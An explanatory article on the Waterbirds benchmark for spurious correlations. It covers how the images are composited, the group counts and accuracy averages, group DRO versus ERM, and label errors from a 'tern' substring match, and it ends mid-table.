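# The Waterbirds image dataset and the flaws in its construction

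## What was Waterbirds built to test?

Waterbirds is a set of bird images for testing whether a classifier recognizes the bird or the scenery around it. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made the images by cutting birds out of one photo collection, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), and pasting them onto scenes from another, Places. The classifier must label each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In 95% of the training images, the scene matches the bird, with waterbirds shown over water and landbirds in a forest. In the test images, the scene matches only half the time, so a classifier that has learned to recognize water rather than waterbirds makes many errors.

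The dataset is still in wide use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) uses four "widely used benchmarks for spurious correlation" in its experiments, including Waterbirds.

### Spurious correlations and groups

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not what makes the label true. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of cows and camels. Suppose 95% of the cow photos in a collection have grass in the background and 95% of the camel photos have sand. A classifier can then label most of the photos correctly by the color of the ground, but one that does so will probably mislabel a cow on a beach as a camel.

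In Waterbirds, the label is the type of bird and the misleading feature is the background. Two types of bird and two types of background make four groups. The majority groups are landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, and the minority groups are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Waterbirds on land are the rarest, with 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it does worst on. It reveals failures on small groups that overall accuracy can hide. For example, a classifier that ignores the bird and labels an image "waterbird" whenever it contains water would get every majority image right and every minority image wrong. *SAGE* (2026) counts 4,555 majority images and 240 minority images in the training set. On new images with the same mix, this classifier would have an overall accuracy of 95.0% and a worst-group accuracy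 of zero.

Real networks do a little better than that. In tests by You and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 96.98% of landbirds on land and 96.26% of waterbirds on water, but only 56.98% of waterbirds on land and 35.68% of landbirds on water. Weighted by each group's share of the training set, these accuracies average 94.0%. That average alone doesn't show that the network misclassifies nearly two thirds of landbirds on water.

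(The weighting is needed because the test set is balanced. On the raw test images the classifier that looks only at the background would score exactly 50%, which says little about how it would do on data like its training data. Sagawa and colleagues therefore report a reweighted average accuracy: the mean of the four group accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training set. "Average" below always means this.)

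### Two training objectives

The usual way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimization (ERM), which minimizes the average loss over all training examples. The loss $\ell$ is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is for one image. For a model with parameters $\theta$ and $n$ training images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, ERM looks for

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta;(x_i,y_i)).$$

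Every image counts equally in this objective, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it. A model can do badly on all of them with little effect on the total.

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) replaces the average with a maximum. The idea was already in the literature before 2019. It starts from the assumption that the model may later face any mixture of the groups, in unknown proportions, and asks for the model whose loss is lowest under the worst possible mixture. The loss on a mixture is just a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture is always the one that consists entirely of the worst group. That reduces the problem to

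$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \hat P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big],$$

where $\hat P_g$ stands for the training images of group $g$, and the expectation is simply the average loss over them. If waterbirds on land are the worst group, those 56 images now determine the whole objective.

The training program keeps a weight for each group. At each step it raises the weights of groups with high loss, then scales each image's effect on the network by its group's weight. According to Sagawa and colleagues, this adds less than 5% to the running time.

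The larger drawback of group DRO is that someone must record the group of every training image, although the model does not need that information at test time. In Waterbirds these labels take no extra work, since whoever pastes the bird also picks the background. For other datasets they are often expensive to collect. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) treats group DRO as an upper bound on the performance expected of methods without training group labels. Much of the later work on Waterbirds consists of attempts to get close to that bound with fewer group labels.

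### Why build a dataset instead of finding one?

The 2019 paper also used two existing datasets with spurious correlations. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photos, hair color is correlated with gender. In MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs, words like "never" are correlated with contradiction. Researchers can't control the correlation or the rare groups in either dataset, but the rare groups are fairly large. CelebA has 1,387 blond men among its 162,770 training images, and the smallest MultiNLI group has 1,521 examples.

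CUB is far smaller, with 11,788 photos in all, but composing the images let Sagawa and colleagues set the strength of the correlation and produce as many test images of the rare combinations as of the common ones. They pasted half of the test waterbirds onto land and half of the test landbirds onto water. They split the validation set, which researchers use to choose training settings, the same way. It has 133 waterbirds on land; with the training set's proportions it would have had about 14, too few for a useful measurement. The published code also lets others change the backgrounds and the relative sizes of the groups.

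The balanced validation set makes the test somewhat easier than the problem it represents. Someone with a real, skewed dataset would normally split off a validation set that was just as skewed. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge this, but they chose a balanced set so that they could compare training methods under stable settings. They expected tuning for worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier without it.

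### The founding experiment

Sagawa and colleagues used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, though small by today's standards. They started from pretrained weights and trained it on Waterbirds with ERM and with group DRO, under three regimes.

The first training regime followed ordinary practice, with 300 passes through the training set and a weak L2 penalty. An L2 penalty adds $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, which discourages large parameter values and so limits how closely the network can fit its training data. The usual strength is $\lambda = 0.0001$. The second regime raised it to $\lambda = 1.0$. The third returned to the weak penalty but stopped after a single pass, which also keeps the network from fitting all of its training data. L2 penalties and early stopping are both forms of regularization, the general term for methods that limit a model's fit to its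 training data.

| Regime | Method | Training, average | Training, worst group | Test, average | Test, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ERM | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Standard | Group DRO | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong L2 penalty | ERM | 97.6 | 35.7 | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| Strong L2 penalty | Group DRO | 99.1 | 97.5 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | ERM | 86.2 | 7.1 | 93.8 | 6.7 |
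| Early stopping | Group DRO | 80.1 | 74.2 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

All figures are accuracies in percent. (With early stopping the test figures are mostly higher than the training figures. The likely reason is that the program logged training accuracy during the single pass, while the network was still learning.)

Random guessing between the two possible answers would score 50% in every group. The standard ERM model averages 97.3% but scores only ten points above chance on its worst group. The regularized ERM models score far below chance on theirs. If those birds were merely hard to classify, accuracy would be around 50%. A score of 6.7% means that something leads the model to the wrong answer nearly every time, and the background is the obvious candidate. After one pass over the training data, ERM scores 93.8% on average and 6.7% on its worst group, close to the 95.0% and zero that a classifier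 using only the background would get.

Group DRO with either kind of regularization brings worst-group accuracy to about 85% while barely lowering average accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, sampling the four groups equally often. In a wider search over settings, which included a correction for group size in group DRO, equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM.

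In more recent runs, group DRO still outperforms ERM, but the size of the gap varies. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies of 74.1% for ERM and 86.3% for group DRO, again with a pretrained ResNet-50.

### Why group DRO needed regularization

In the standard regime both methods fitted the training set perfectly, and once that happens their objectives no longer disagree about anything. Write $L$ for the average training loss and $L_g$ for the average loss in group $g$, which has $n_g$ images. Losses are never negative, so

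$$L \;\le\; \max_g L_g \;\le\; \frac{n}{\min_g n_g}\, L.$$

For Waterbirds, the factor on the right is 4,795/56, or about 86. If ERM reduces the average loss to one millionth, the worst group's loss is at most 86 millionths. When ERM brings the average loss this close to zero, the worst group's loss is also close to zero, and group DRO has almost nothing left to reduce.

That leaves the generalization gap, the difference between accuracy on training images and on new ones. For the standard ERM model, the gap is 2.7 points on average and 40 points in the worst group. Regularization narrows the gap but also prevents the network from fitting every training image, so the choice of objective affects which images it gets wrong. With the strong penalty, ERM misclassifies many minority images because they barely affect the average, and its worst-group accuracy drops to 35.7% even on the training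 set. Group DRO keeps worst-group training accuracy at 97.5%, and much of the advantage carries over to the test set.

The paper states this more strongly than its Waterbirds results justify. It describes group DRO without strong regularization as performing much like ERM, which is true on CelebA (41.1% for both) and MultiNLI (66.4% against 65.7%). On Waterbirds, group DRO was 16.9 points ahead even before strong regularization added another eight or nine. This gap is consistent with the inequality above, which shows that the two objectives share their best solutions. A large network has many such solutions, and two training runs can end at different ones.

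A follow-up by part of the same team, *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), examined which one a network ends at. The researchers trained simple classifiers of increasing size on features from a fixed, pretrained network, and gave the minority groups extra weight. The best classifier used only 90 random features. It misclassified some training images and had a worst-group test error of 26.6%. Classifiers large enough to fit every training image had a worst-group test error of 42.4% at best.

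The researchers think large models tend toward solutions that require memorizing few examples. A model that relies on the background only has to memorize the 240 minority images, and memorizing them doesn't help it classify new birds. In simulated data, larger models stopped doing worse when the researchers replaced the spurious feature with noise or made the majority and minority groups equal in size. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in a simplified setting.

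You et al. looked for where a ResNet-50 stores the images it has memorized. Switching off at most three of its channels changed training accuracy by up to 11.96 points in the minority groups and by no more than 2.15 points in the majority groups. However, even before any channels were switched off, the network fitted only 47.83% of its training images of landbirds on water, so this is rather indirect evidence about networks that fit all their training images.

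### Flaws found later

This test assumes that the labels are right and that the background is the only misleading thing in the picture, but neither assumption fully holds. In *MaskTune*, Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues (2022) found landbirds labeled as waterbirds, as well as scenes from Places that already had birds in them, so one image can show both a landbird and a waterbird under a single label. The original background can also show through around the pasted bird, because the outlines that come with CUB have soft edges. The procedure in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) hardens those edges to prevent this. The composites also look unnatural, and *SpurLens* (2025) warns that large multimodal models may make mistakes for that reason rather than because of the spurious correlation. Some of the groups are also very small. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land, so each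 wrong label among them affects nearly 2% of the group.

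## How are the images made and divided into groups?

Waterbirds contains one composite image for each of the 11,788 photos in CUB, made by placing the cut-out bird on a new scene. Each bird appears only once, so comparing two groups also means comparing different birds. Alavi avoids this in a variant of the dataset by composing new test images for each combination, so every test bird appears in every group.

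### Which birds count as waterbirds

CUB records the species of every bird, and its own task is to tell all 200 species apart. Waterbirds reduces this to two classes. Sagawa and colleagues label a bird as a waterbird if its name is on one of two lists:

- Seabirds: gulls, terns, kittiwakes, jaegers, albatrosses, fulmars, frigatebirds, cormorants, pelicans, puffins and auklets.
- Waterfowl: mallards, gadwalls, mergansers, grebes, guillemots and the Pacific loon.

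Every other bird is a landbird. Many of the names cover several species (CUB has three albatrosses and four auklets), and by Alavi's count the lists cover 43 of the 200 species. The released labels count a few more species as waterbirds, because the script that applies the lists also finds short names inside longer ones. For example, "Eastern towhee" contains "tern", and the species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) marks this relative of the sparrows as a water species.

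"Waterfowl" is a loose heading here, since ornithologists usually keep the word for ducks, geese and swans, which excludes grebes, loons and guillemots. This doesn't affect the labels, because birds on either list count as waterbirds. More importantly, the label depends on the kind of bird, not on where it lives. The red-winged blackbird often nests in marshes but counts as a landbird because it is on neither list.

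In the released dataset, 2,663 images are labeled as waterbirds and 9,125 as landbirds, or about 3.4 landbirds for every waterbird. A classifier that always predicted "landbird" would be right on 77% of the images.

### Cutting and pasting

CUB also has a segmentation mask for each photo, an image that marks which pixels belong to the bird. Pasting with a mask follows a simple rule. Let $m_p$ be the value of the mask at pixel $p$, which is 1 inside the bird and 0 outside it. Let $b_p$ be the color of that pixel in the CUB photo and $s_p$ its color in the new scene. The color in the composite is then

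$$c_p = m_p\, b_p + (1-m_p)\, s_p.$$

Inside the outline the composite shows the CUB photo, and everywhere else it shows the scene. (Along a soft edge, $m_p$ falls between 0 and 1, so a pixel with $m_p = 0.8$ is 80% CUB photo and 20% scene.)

In their paper, Sagawa and colleagues don't describe the size or position of the pasted bird. The released images range from 121 to 500 pixels in width, which suggests that the script fits each scene to the dimensions of the CUB photo and keeps the bird at its original size and position. A gull that filled half of its original photo would then fill half of the composite, however distant the ocean behind it looks.

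### The four kinds of background

Waterbirds takes its backgrounds from four categories of Places, a database of 10 million scene photos. The water backgrounds show oceans and natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo forests and broadleaf forests.

"Land" in Waterbirds therefore always means forest. The land categories include no meadows, deserts or streets, and the water categories include no rivers or swamps. A network could distinguish the two kinds of background quite well by detecting dense foliage, without learning anything more general about habitats. The test images use the same four categories as the training images, but pair them with each type of bird in different proportions. Results on Waterbirds thus show how well a classifier performs when a familiar background stops predicting the label, but give little evidence of how it would perform on an unfamiliar one.

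Sagawa and colleagues released the images with the script that made them, `generate_waterbirds.py`. The image folder is named `waterbird_complete95_forest2water2`, apparently after the 95% correlation and the two forest categories and two water categories. They took the backgrounds from the high-resolution training images of Places.

Anyone who reruns the script will get a slightly different dataset, because the random seeds differ. Most users don't need to rerun it, because they can download the finished images directly or through WILDS, a software package that fetches the dataset automatically. But if one research team downloads Waterbirds and another generates it, they are training and testing on different composites under the same name. The difference could matter most for the smallest group, where a new random draw may replace most of the 56 birds.

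### How training birds get their backgrounds

The 95% match between bird and scene in the training set applies to each type of bird separately. The remaining 5% are 184 of the 3,682 landbirds, placed on water, and 56 of the 1,113 waterbirds, placed on land.

These percentages describe how likely each background is for a given type of bird. A network that takes a shortcut uses the relationship in the other direction: given the background, how likely is each type of bird? Because landbirds are so much more common, the two backgrounds are not equally informative:

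$$P(\text{landbird} \mid \text{land}) = \frac{3498}{3498+56} = 98.4\%,$$

$$P(\text{waterbird} \mid \text{water}) = \frac{1057}{1057+184} = 85.2\%.$$

In the training set, almost all birds on forest backgrounds are landbirds. Water backgrounds predict the label less reliably, and a classifier that labels every bird on water a waterbird will be wrong about one time in seven.

The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Before looking at the image, the odds of a waterbird are 1,113 to 3,682, or about 0.30. A water background is 19 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird (95% against 5%), so it multiplies the odds by 19, to about 5.7. A land background divides them by 19, to about 0.016. The two backgrounds are equally strong evidence, but landbirds are more common, which reinforces the evidence from a land background and partly offsets the evidence from a water background.

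Both the background and the class frequencies therefore bias a network towards labelling waterbirds on land as landbirds. For landbirds on water, only the background favours the wrong label. Yet the network that You and colleagues tested did worse on landbirds on water. The group with the lowest accuracy is not always the smallest, so readers can't tell from worst-group accuracy alone which group the model did worst on.

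The division into four groups is also a choice. It ignores species and counts lakes and oceans as the same background. A researcher could instead define eight groups from two types of bird and four types of scene, or leave out a distinction that turns out to matter. Sagawa and colleagues tested how much an imprecise division hurts performance, using the CelebA face photos rather than Waterbirds. They replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, which together with hair color made 64 groups. On that dataset, group DRO kept most of its advantage over ERM. Its accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when it had the correct groups and 37.8% for ERM.

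### Training, validation and test sets

CUB's official split has 5,994 training photos and 5,794 test photos. Sagawa and colleagues kept the test photos for testing and randomly set aside 20% of the training photos for validation, which left 4,795 for training.

The full counts, with the even split between backgrounds in validation and test, are:

| Group | Training | Validation | Test | Share of training set | Share of test set |
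|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 | 73.0% | 38.9% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 | 3.8% | 38.9% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 | 1.2% | 11.1% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 | 22.0% | 11.1% |
| Total | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 | 100% | 100% |

*SAGE* gives the training and validation counts. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering the internal representations of image models, gives the test set's total of 5,794 images and its count of 642 waterbirds on land. Since the test set splits each type of bird evenly between land and water backgrounds, there must also be 642 waterbirds on water, and the remaining 4,510 images must be 2,255 landbirds on each background.

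This test set, which writers often call "balanced", is balanced only within each type of bird. The landbird groups are about 3.5 times as large as the waterbird groups. Because each type is split evenly between land and water backgrounds, the background is useless as a clue to the type of bird. In the test set, 22.2% of the birds on water are waterbirds, and so are 22.2% of the birds on land.

With the training set's proportions, the test set would have had about 64 waterbirds on land, a tenth of the actual number. Because of the even split, the validation set has 599 images from the two minority groups, compared with 240 in the training set, although it is only a quarter of the size. One use of these images is to choose the final model. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), for instance, selects the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set.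 This requires knowing the group of every validation image, even if the training method uses no groups.

Alavi marks such methods separately in comparisons. Just Train Twice and group DRO use group labels to select a model. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network, uses them for the images it retrains on. A method that retrained on the validation images would have 133 waterbirds on land to learn from, more than twice as many as in the training set. So when a paper describes a method as working "without group labels", the method may still use them for validation.

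Published tables of the counts can be wrong, too. *Simple Data Balancing Achieves Competitive Worst-Group-Accuracy* (2021) has the right four training counts under the wrong headings. It swaps both the bird types and the backgrounds, so it lists 3,498 waterbirds on water and 56 landbirds on water. The mistake is clear from the class totals, which come to 3,682 waterbirds and 1,113 landbirds, although CUB has far more landbirds than waterbirds. A reader who relied on the table would think the smallest group was landbirds on water, when it is waterbirds on land.

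### Two different averages

Written as a formula, with $a_g$ for the accuracy on the test images of group $g$ and $n_g^{\text{train}}$ for the number of its training images, the reweighted average that Sagawa and colleagues report is

$$A_{\text{reweighted}} = \sum_g \frac{n_g^{\text{train}}}{n^{\text{train}}}\, a_g.$$

The plain test average has the same form, with the test counts in place of the training counts. Suppose a model gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 75% of landbirds on water, 60% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its reweighted average is

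$$\frac{3498(99) + 184(75) + 56(60) + 1057(95)}{4795} = 96.7\%,$$

while its plain test average is

$$\frac{2255(99) + 2255(75) + 642(60) + 642(95)}{5794} = 84.9\%.$$

The two averages differ by almost 12 points, even though they are computed from the same predictions. Most of the difference comes from the landbirds on water, which have a weight of 3.8% in the reweighted average and 38.9% in the plain test average. The difference is larger for less robust models. The network that You and colleagues tested has a reweighted average of 94.0%, but its plain test average would be 68.6% with the same group accuracies.

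The choice of average can even reverse a comparison between models. A second model might do about equally well on all groups, with accuracies of 94%, 91%, 90% and 93% in the same order. Its reweighted average is 93.6%, three points below the first model's, but its plain test average is 92.3%, seven points above. The reweighted average therefore makes the second model seem to give up some average accuracy for better worst-group accuracy, while the plain average makes it seem better on both.

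Both averages are valid. The reweighted average estimates accuracy on new images in which the training correlation still holds, and the plain average estimates accuracy after the correlation has disappeared. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* also uses the reweighted average, but for a different reason, the uncertainty in estimating accuracy on small groups. However, the even split reduces this uncertainty by putting more minority images in the test set, and the reweighting then restores the training proportions.

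SpuCo, a software toolkit for research on spurious correlations, applies the same weighting automatically. The test sets it generates are balanced across all groups, so a plain average over them would count every group equally. This third kind of average would be 82.25% for the first model above.

Papers differ in which average they report, and a column headed "average accuracy" may not make it clear. If a paper gives all four group accuracies, a reader can compute both versions from the counts in the table above. If it gives only the average and the worst-group accuracy, there is still a partial check. Every group makes up at least 11.1% of the test images. A model with worst-group accuracy $w$ (in percent) therefore loses at least $0.111(100-w)$ points from its plain test average, even if it makes no mistakes on the other three groups:

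$$A_{\text{plain}} \;\le\; 100 - 0.111\,(100-w).$$

The standard ERM model in the 2019 paper had a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%, so its plain test average can't have been above 95.6%. The published average is 97.3%, so it must have been reweighted. This check is much less useful for robust models. The best group DRO model had an average accuracy of 93.5% and a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%, which are possible with or without reweighting.

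## Which birds carry the wrong label, and why?

The eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood-pewee are landbirds, but the released dataset labels them as waterbirds. The towhee is a large sparrow that scratches for food among dead leaves, the meadowlark lives in grassland, and the wood-pewee catches insects from a perch in a tree. Their only connection to waterbirds is that "eastern" and "western" contain the word "tern", the name of a seabird.

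### How the script picks out waterbirds

The script looks for each listed name anywhere inside a species name, as Alavi explains, so the single entry "gull" covers all eight gulls in CUB. This is safe for a long word like "cormorant", which is unlikely to turn up inside another bird's name by accident. It isn't safe for "tern". In Python, the language of the script, the expression

`"tern" in "western_meadowlark"`

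is true, and so the meadowlark becomes a waterbird. (The script must ignore capital letters, or "Tern" would not match "Western".)

Of CUB's 200 species names, twelve contain "tern", one of the 17 entries on the lists. Seven of the twelve are terns. The western grebe and the western gull are waterbirds anyway, and also match "grebe" and "gull". The other three, the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood-pewee, are landbirds wrongly labeled as waterbirds. Names with "Northern" in them don't match because of the "h", and no other entry on the lists produces a false match.

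The labels are inconsistent among related birds. Of the two towhees in CUB, the eastern towhee is labeled a waterbird and the green-tailed towhee a landbird. Similarly, the wood-pewee is labeled a waterbird, but its close relative the olive-sided flycatcher is labeled a landbird.

### Three accounts of one error

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues reported the problem in 2022 and published a corrected version of the dataset. They wrote that some landbirds had the wrong label "because the names of the species are similar", but did not say which species. The names are similar only when a program compares their letters, though the explanation sounds as if a person mixed up two similar birds.

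*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) names all three species and cites the 2022 paper for the error. Alavi explains how the error arose but names only the western meadowlark and the western wood-pewee.

Judging by Alavi's own counts, the third species probably belongs on the list. Alavi finds 2,483 waterbird images with whole-word matching, while the released dataset has 2,663. The difference of 180 images fits three species with 60 photos each, close to the CUB average of about 59 per species. If only two species were wrong, they would need 90 photos each. The species counts also fit, since 43 species are on the lists and the false matches bring the total to 46.

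### How many images are affected?

The 180 images are only 1.5% of the dataset, but they are all in the smaller class, where they make up 6.8% of the images.

The breakdown by split can only be estimated. CUB's official split puts about 30 photos of each species in the training half, so roughly 90 of the 180 images are in the test set. A random fifth of the other 90, about 18, went to validation, which leaves about 72 for training. The script chose each background based on the label, even when the label was wrong, so it placed about 95% of these landbirds on water in training and about half of them in validation and testing.

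| Split | Images labeled "waterbird" | Of these, really landbirds | Share | Shown on land | Shown on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1,113 | about 72 | 6.5% | about 4 | about 68 |
| Validation | 266 | about 18 | 6.8% | about 9 | about 9 |
| Test | 1,284 | about 90 | 7.0% | about 45 | about 45 |
| Total | 2,663 | 180 | 6.8% | about 58 | about 122 |

For the 56 training waterbirds on land, the expected number of wrong labels is 56 × 72/1,113, or 3.6. If the script drew these birds at random from the 1,113, the chance that between one and seven are mislabeled is about 95%, and the chance that none are is about 2%. So the smallest group probably contains a few landbirds, but the exact number depends on the script's one random draw.

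Four images out of 4,795 have little effect on ERM, but they make up 7% of the group DRO objective when waterbirds on land are the worst group. Just Train Twice would have a similar problem, because it trains one model and then gives extra weight to the training images that model got wrong. The first model will almost certainly get a towhee in a forest "wrong" if the image is labeled "waterbird".

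The larger effect on the training set is easy to miss, because it concerns the other minority group. According to the labels, 184 landbirds appear on water. Adding the 68 or so mislabeled ones gives about 252, so some 27% of the landbirds that a network sees on water have the label "waterbird". These are the very images that should teach it to ignore the water, and more than a quarter of them teach the opposite. They also make the background look more informative than it is. Going by the birds themselves, only about 80% of the training birds on water are waterbirds, not 85.2%:

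$$\frac{1057-68}{1057+184} = 79.7\%.$$

### What would a perfect bird expert score?

Imagine a model that recognizes the true type of every bird and ignores the background completely. It would get all 4,510 test images of labeled landbirds right. It would also call the 90 or so towhees, meadowlarks and wood-pewees landbirds, and the test would mark every one of those answers wrong. If half of them are on each background, its accuracy in both waterbird groups is

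$$\frac{642-45}{642} = 93.0\%.$$

An even split gives the highest worst-group accuracy. If 50 of the 90 birds had forest backgrounds, the expert's accuracy on waterbirds on land would be 92.2%. Its average accuracy would still be high, at about 98.4% with or without reweighting.

For strong models, seven points is a lot. The best group DRO model in the 2019 paper had a worst-group accuracy of 91.4%. If its worst group was one of the two waterbird groups, it made about 55 errors there, and as many as 45 of them could have been correct identifications. For weak models the wrong test labels matter much less. The standard ERM model, at 60.0%, would have made about 257 errors in a group of that size, and discounting 45 of them would only raise its score to 64.5%. (Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues report a gain of about 20 points for ERM after fixing labels and backgrounds together, so something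 other than wrong test labels must account for most of it.)

### Why 93% is not a strict ceiling

The calculation assumes a model that classifies birds by their true type. But a network is trained only on the labels, which are wrong in the same way in training and testing. Every eastern towhee in the dataset is labeled a "waterbird", for example, so a network can learn to classify them that way.

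The wrong labels in Waterbirds differ from random label noise because the label is a fixed function of the species. Let $t(s)$ be the true type of species $s$ and $h(s)$ the label that the script gives it. The two differ for only three species. In the waterbird groups, a model that computes $t(s)$ scores about 93%, while a model that computes $h(s)$ scores 100% despite being wrong about those three species. If 7% of the images in these groups had instead been mislabeled at random, nothing in the images would reveal which labels had been changed, so no model could expect to score above 93%.

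It seems realistic for a network to learn $h$, because the birds are distinguishable. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2020) trained networks on CUB's original task of telling all 200 species apart, again with about 30 training photos per species. Five runs of a standard ResNet-50 all classified the same 73% of test images correctly, and combinations of stronger models reached 95.34%. Compared with that task, learning three exceptions from about 24 images each doesn't look difficult.

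The backgrounds make it harder for a network to learn the exception for towhees. About 68 of the 72 mislabeled training birds are on water, so a network that has learned to connect water with waterbirds already gets them right and learns little about towhees from them. It needs the exception only for the four or so birds on land. The test set has about 45 mislabeled birds on land, and they may be the hardest images in the dataset, because each shows a landbird against a forest but the expected answer is "waterbird". Another 45 or so are on water, and a network that uses only the background gets all of these right, while a bird expert gets them all wrong.

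So the error lowers nearly every model's accuracy on waterbirds on land, and on waterbirds on water it raises the accuracy of models that use the shortcut the dataset was built to expose. Choosing a model by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set doesn't help, since about 9 of the 133 validation waterbirds on land have the same wrong label. If anything, it favors models that have learned these exceptions.

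Published scores fit this picture fairly well. On the original dataset, Jo and colleagues report 90.6% for group DRO and 90.8% for their own method, and Alavi reports 92.2% for deep feature reweighting. But Alavi also reports 94.0% for a method that trains on copies of each bird with the background swapped, which is more than the bird expert could get. If that run used the released labels, as Alavi's description of Waterbirds as a standard benchmark suggests, the network must have classified some of the towhees, meadowlarks or wood-pewees as waterbirds. Swapping backgrounds would make this easier to learn, since the background would no longer predict the label. A score above 93% on the released labels is therefore not entirely a good sign, because the last few points can only come from learning the wrong labels.

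None of this helps a model that never trains on the labels, such as a general-purpose model that someone asks whether a picture shows a waterbird. It can't learn that the dataset labels towhees as waterbirds. For such a model, 93% is close to the limit, unless it happens to misclassify some of these birds and so match their wrong labels.

### Errors inherited from CUB

Anderson and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Van Horn and colleagues that about 4% of CUB's own species labels are wrong. That is roughly 470 photos, well over twice the number affected by the "tern" error.

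Most of CUB's labeling errors probably do no harm in Waterbirds, because an error matters only if it changes the bird's class. If CUB labels a herring gull as a California gull, the bird is still a waterbird, and a sparrow labeled as another sparrow is still a landbird. People mostly confuse birds that look alike, and these usually belong to the same family and so to the same class. If the wrong labels were spread at random over all species, about a third of them would change the class.

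Anderson and colleagues obtained the corrected labels and built a cleaned version of CUB with them. They dropped 119 training photos and 133 test photos, about half of the estimated errors, because the correct species was not among CUB's 200. Many of these photos may still have the right label in Waterbirds, since a gull of a species missing from CUB is still a waterbird. On the 200-species task, the cleaned data raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points for every method they tried, but there is no reason to expect a gain that large with two classes.

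The "tern" error affects fewer images but does more harm, because all 180 are landbirds labeled as waterbirds.

### Is a kingfisher a waterbird?

Some labels look wrong but follow from the definition, which classifies birds by kind, not habitat. Waterbirds labels CUB's five kingfisher species and two waterthrush species as landbirds, even though many kingfishers dive for fish and waterthrushes, which are warblers, feed along streams.

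That definition is debatable, but it isn't a mistake in the way the towhee's label is. No sensible definition of "waterbird" includes the western wood-pewee and excludes the belted kingfisher.

The definition gives all five kingfishers the same label, so a network can learn a general rule about kingfishers during training. But the "tern" error gives the two towhees different labels, and the network has to learn each such exception individually.

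The dataset's definition of a waterbird could still cause more misclassified images than the "tern" error if a model uses a different definition. There are about 410 photos of kingfishers and waterthrushes, about 200 of them in the test set. If a model called all of them waterbirds, its accuracy on landbirds would fall by about 4.5 points. This would not normally change its worst-group accuracy, because the "tern" error lowers its accuracy on waterbirds by 7 points.

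### The error in later work

Correcting the labels takes a few minutes. Alavi matched whole words when rebuilding the dataset. The corrected version by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues has been public since 2022, but the original labels are still in circulation.

In October 2026, *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* introduced a test called Waterbird-Edit. Knowledge editing means changing a particular fact in a trained model without affecting its other knowledge. The test uses the original CUB photos and sorts all 200 species into "water" and "land". Its table lists the eastern towhee, the western meadowlark and the western wood-pewee as water species, and the kingfishers and waterthrushes as land species. Someone labeling the birds independently would be unlikely to mark those three as water species, so the labels very likely come from the 2019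 script.

The mistake does more damage here than in the original dataset, because the test presents the labels as facts about habitat. One version of its question is "Is the bird shown here adapted for life in water or on land?" The researchers asked the models questions like this and kept the photos where the answer disagreed with the table. A model that correctly says a towhee is adapted for land is therefore marked wrong, and the photo can be kept as an error to "correct".

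It is hard to say how often birds were mislabeled. Of the 500 photos in the final test, 208 have the label "water", and 190 of those show no water in the background. Some of the 190 are probably ordinary seabirds photographed on rocks or in the air, but any mislabeled towhees, meadowlarks and wood-pewees would also be among them. For each of these land birds, the edit teaches the model that the bird is a water bird, and the test then checks whether the model gives the same answer for another photo of the species.

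## What do the backgrounds and the cut-outs bring in by accident?

Some composites would be misleading even if every label were corrected, because the scenes from Places can already contain birds. If the script pastes a cardinal onto an ocean photo with gulls in it, the only label is still "landbird".

### Birds in the background

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed such images by hand when they corrected the dataset. They don't give the number of images they removed, or explain how visible a background bird had to be to count. On their release page, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues mention only "some label and image noise" in the original dataset. (Comparing their image files with the original 11,788 should reveal the number.)

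The extra birds probably affect some groups much more than others. Gulls and ducks are easy to see on open water, while a songbird in a forest scene is usually small and half hidden by leaves. Most of the visible background birds are therefore likely to be waterbirds in water scenes, where they agree with the label of a pasted waterbird and contradict the label of a pasted landbird. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of the water scenes contain a visible waterbird. The expected numbers of images are then:

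| Group | Extra bird and label | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | Agree | 21 | 13 |
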